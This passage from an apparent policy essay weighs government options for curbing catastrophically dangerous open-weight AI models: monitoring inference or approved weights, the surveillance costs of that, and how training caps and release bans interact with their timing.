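Barnett describes two ways to monitor inference if a catastrophically dangerous model existed. Governments could look for prohibited work, such as bioweapons development and AI research, or check that chips run only approved models.

To look for prohibited work, a person or program would have to examine what people do with their models. This would have the same weakness as Anthropic's biology filters, which can't reliably tell dangerous research from medicine. Checking which model is running would intrude less, because inspectors could compare the weights with an approved copy without reading any conversations. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so inspectors would have to approve every customised model or forbid customisation, which is one of the main reasons companies choose open models.

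Either kind of monitoring could catch a gang renting hundreds of chips in a large data centre, but would miss one with eight chips in a flat. To detect the smaller group, governments would have to move even small clusters into monitored sites.

The objection about surveillance applies even to milder plans. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft, which doesn't restrict what people ask existing models, creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the current course creates more. They also accept that inspections could leak sensitive information. A government that monitored small private computers would have far more opportunity to spy on its critics than it would under their draft.

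Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. That precedent supports inspecting data centres, but it applies less well to private computers, which are far more numerous than the nuclear sites were and are not owned by governments.

Monitoring large providers therefore seems worth considering if an open model turns out to be catastrophically dangerous. If the danger were less severe, monitoring everyone who owns a few chips would be very hard to justify.

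### When the rules arrive

What a cap or a release ban can achieve depends on who already has a dangerous ability when it takes effect.

| When the rule takes effect | With only a cap | With only a release ban |
|---|---|---|
| Before any model has the ability | Nobody has it until better methods make it possible under the cap | Closed developers can build it, and it becomes public only through theft or a developer outside the ban |
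| After a closed model has it, but before an open one does | It stays private until someone publishes or steals the model, or open developers catch up | It stays private unless someone steals the model or a developer outside the ban catches up |
| After an open model has it | It is public | It is public |

Combining the rules helps most in the middle row, because the ban stops a closed company from publishing its old model and the cap slows everyone trying to match it. For hacking, AISI's estimates suggest that this stage lasts four to seven months, and governments could easily take that long to agree on how to define the ability.

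A worldwide ban on releasing model weights that began in December 2024 would have kept weights at the level of OpenAI's closed o1 from becoming public. A ban that began a year later would have been too late, because by December 2025 the open DeepSeek-V3.2 had passed o1 on Epoch's index.

Shorter delays matter too. A worldwide release ban starting on 1 August 2026 would have come days too late to stop the release of K3 but in time to stop GLM-5.3. A cap on new training runs imposed the same day might have had no effect on GLM-5.3, because Z.ai may already have finished its post-training.

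Announcing a rule in advance can encourage developers to release models before it takes effect. The Chinese draft doesn't cover technology that is already public, so ChinaTalk sees an incentive for companies to rush out large models before the final version. A treaty would take much longer to negotiate than a national rule, and developers who expected it to ban releases would have the same incentive throughout the negotiations.

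China's interim measure offers a partial solution. Its requirement to register exports took effect the day it was announced and covers transfers already under way. Registration doesn't block a release, but governments could take the same approach with a temporary ban on publishing models above a set level, starting the day negotiations open. If tests later showed that a withheld model was safe, its developer could publish it. The ban would mean some months of lost business and research, mostly for companies that build on open models.

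The notice period for a ban would have to be very short. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within eleven days of launching the model, so a developer with a finished model could easily publish its weights before a ban announced a month ahead took effect.
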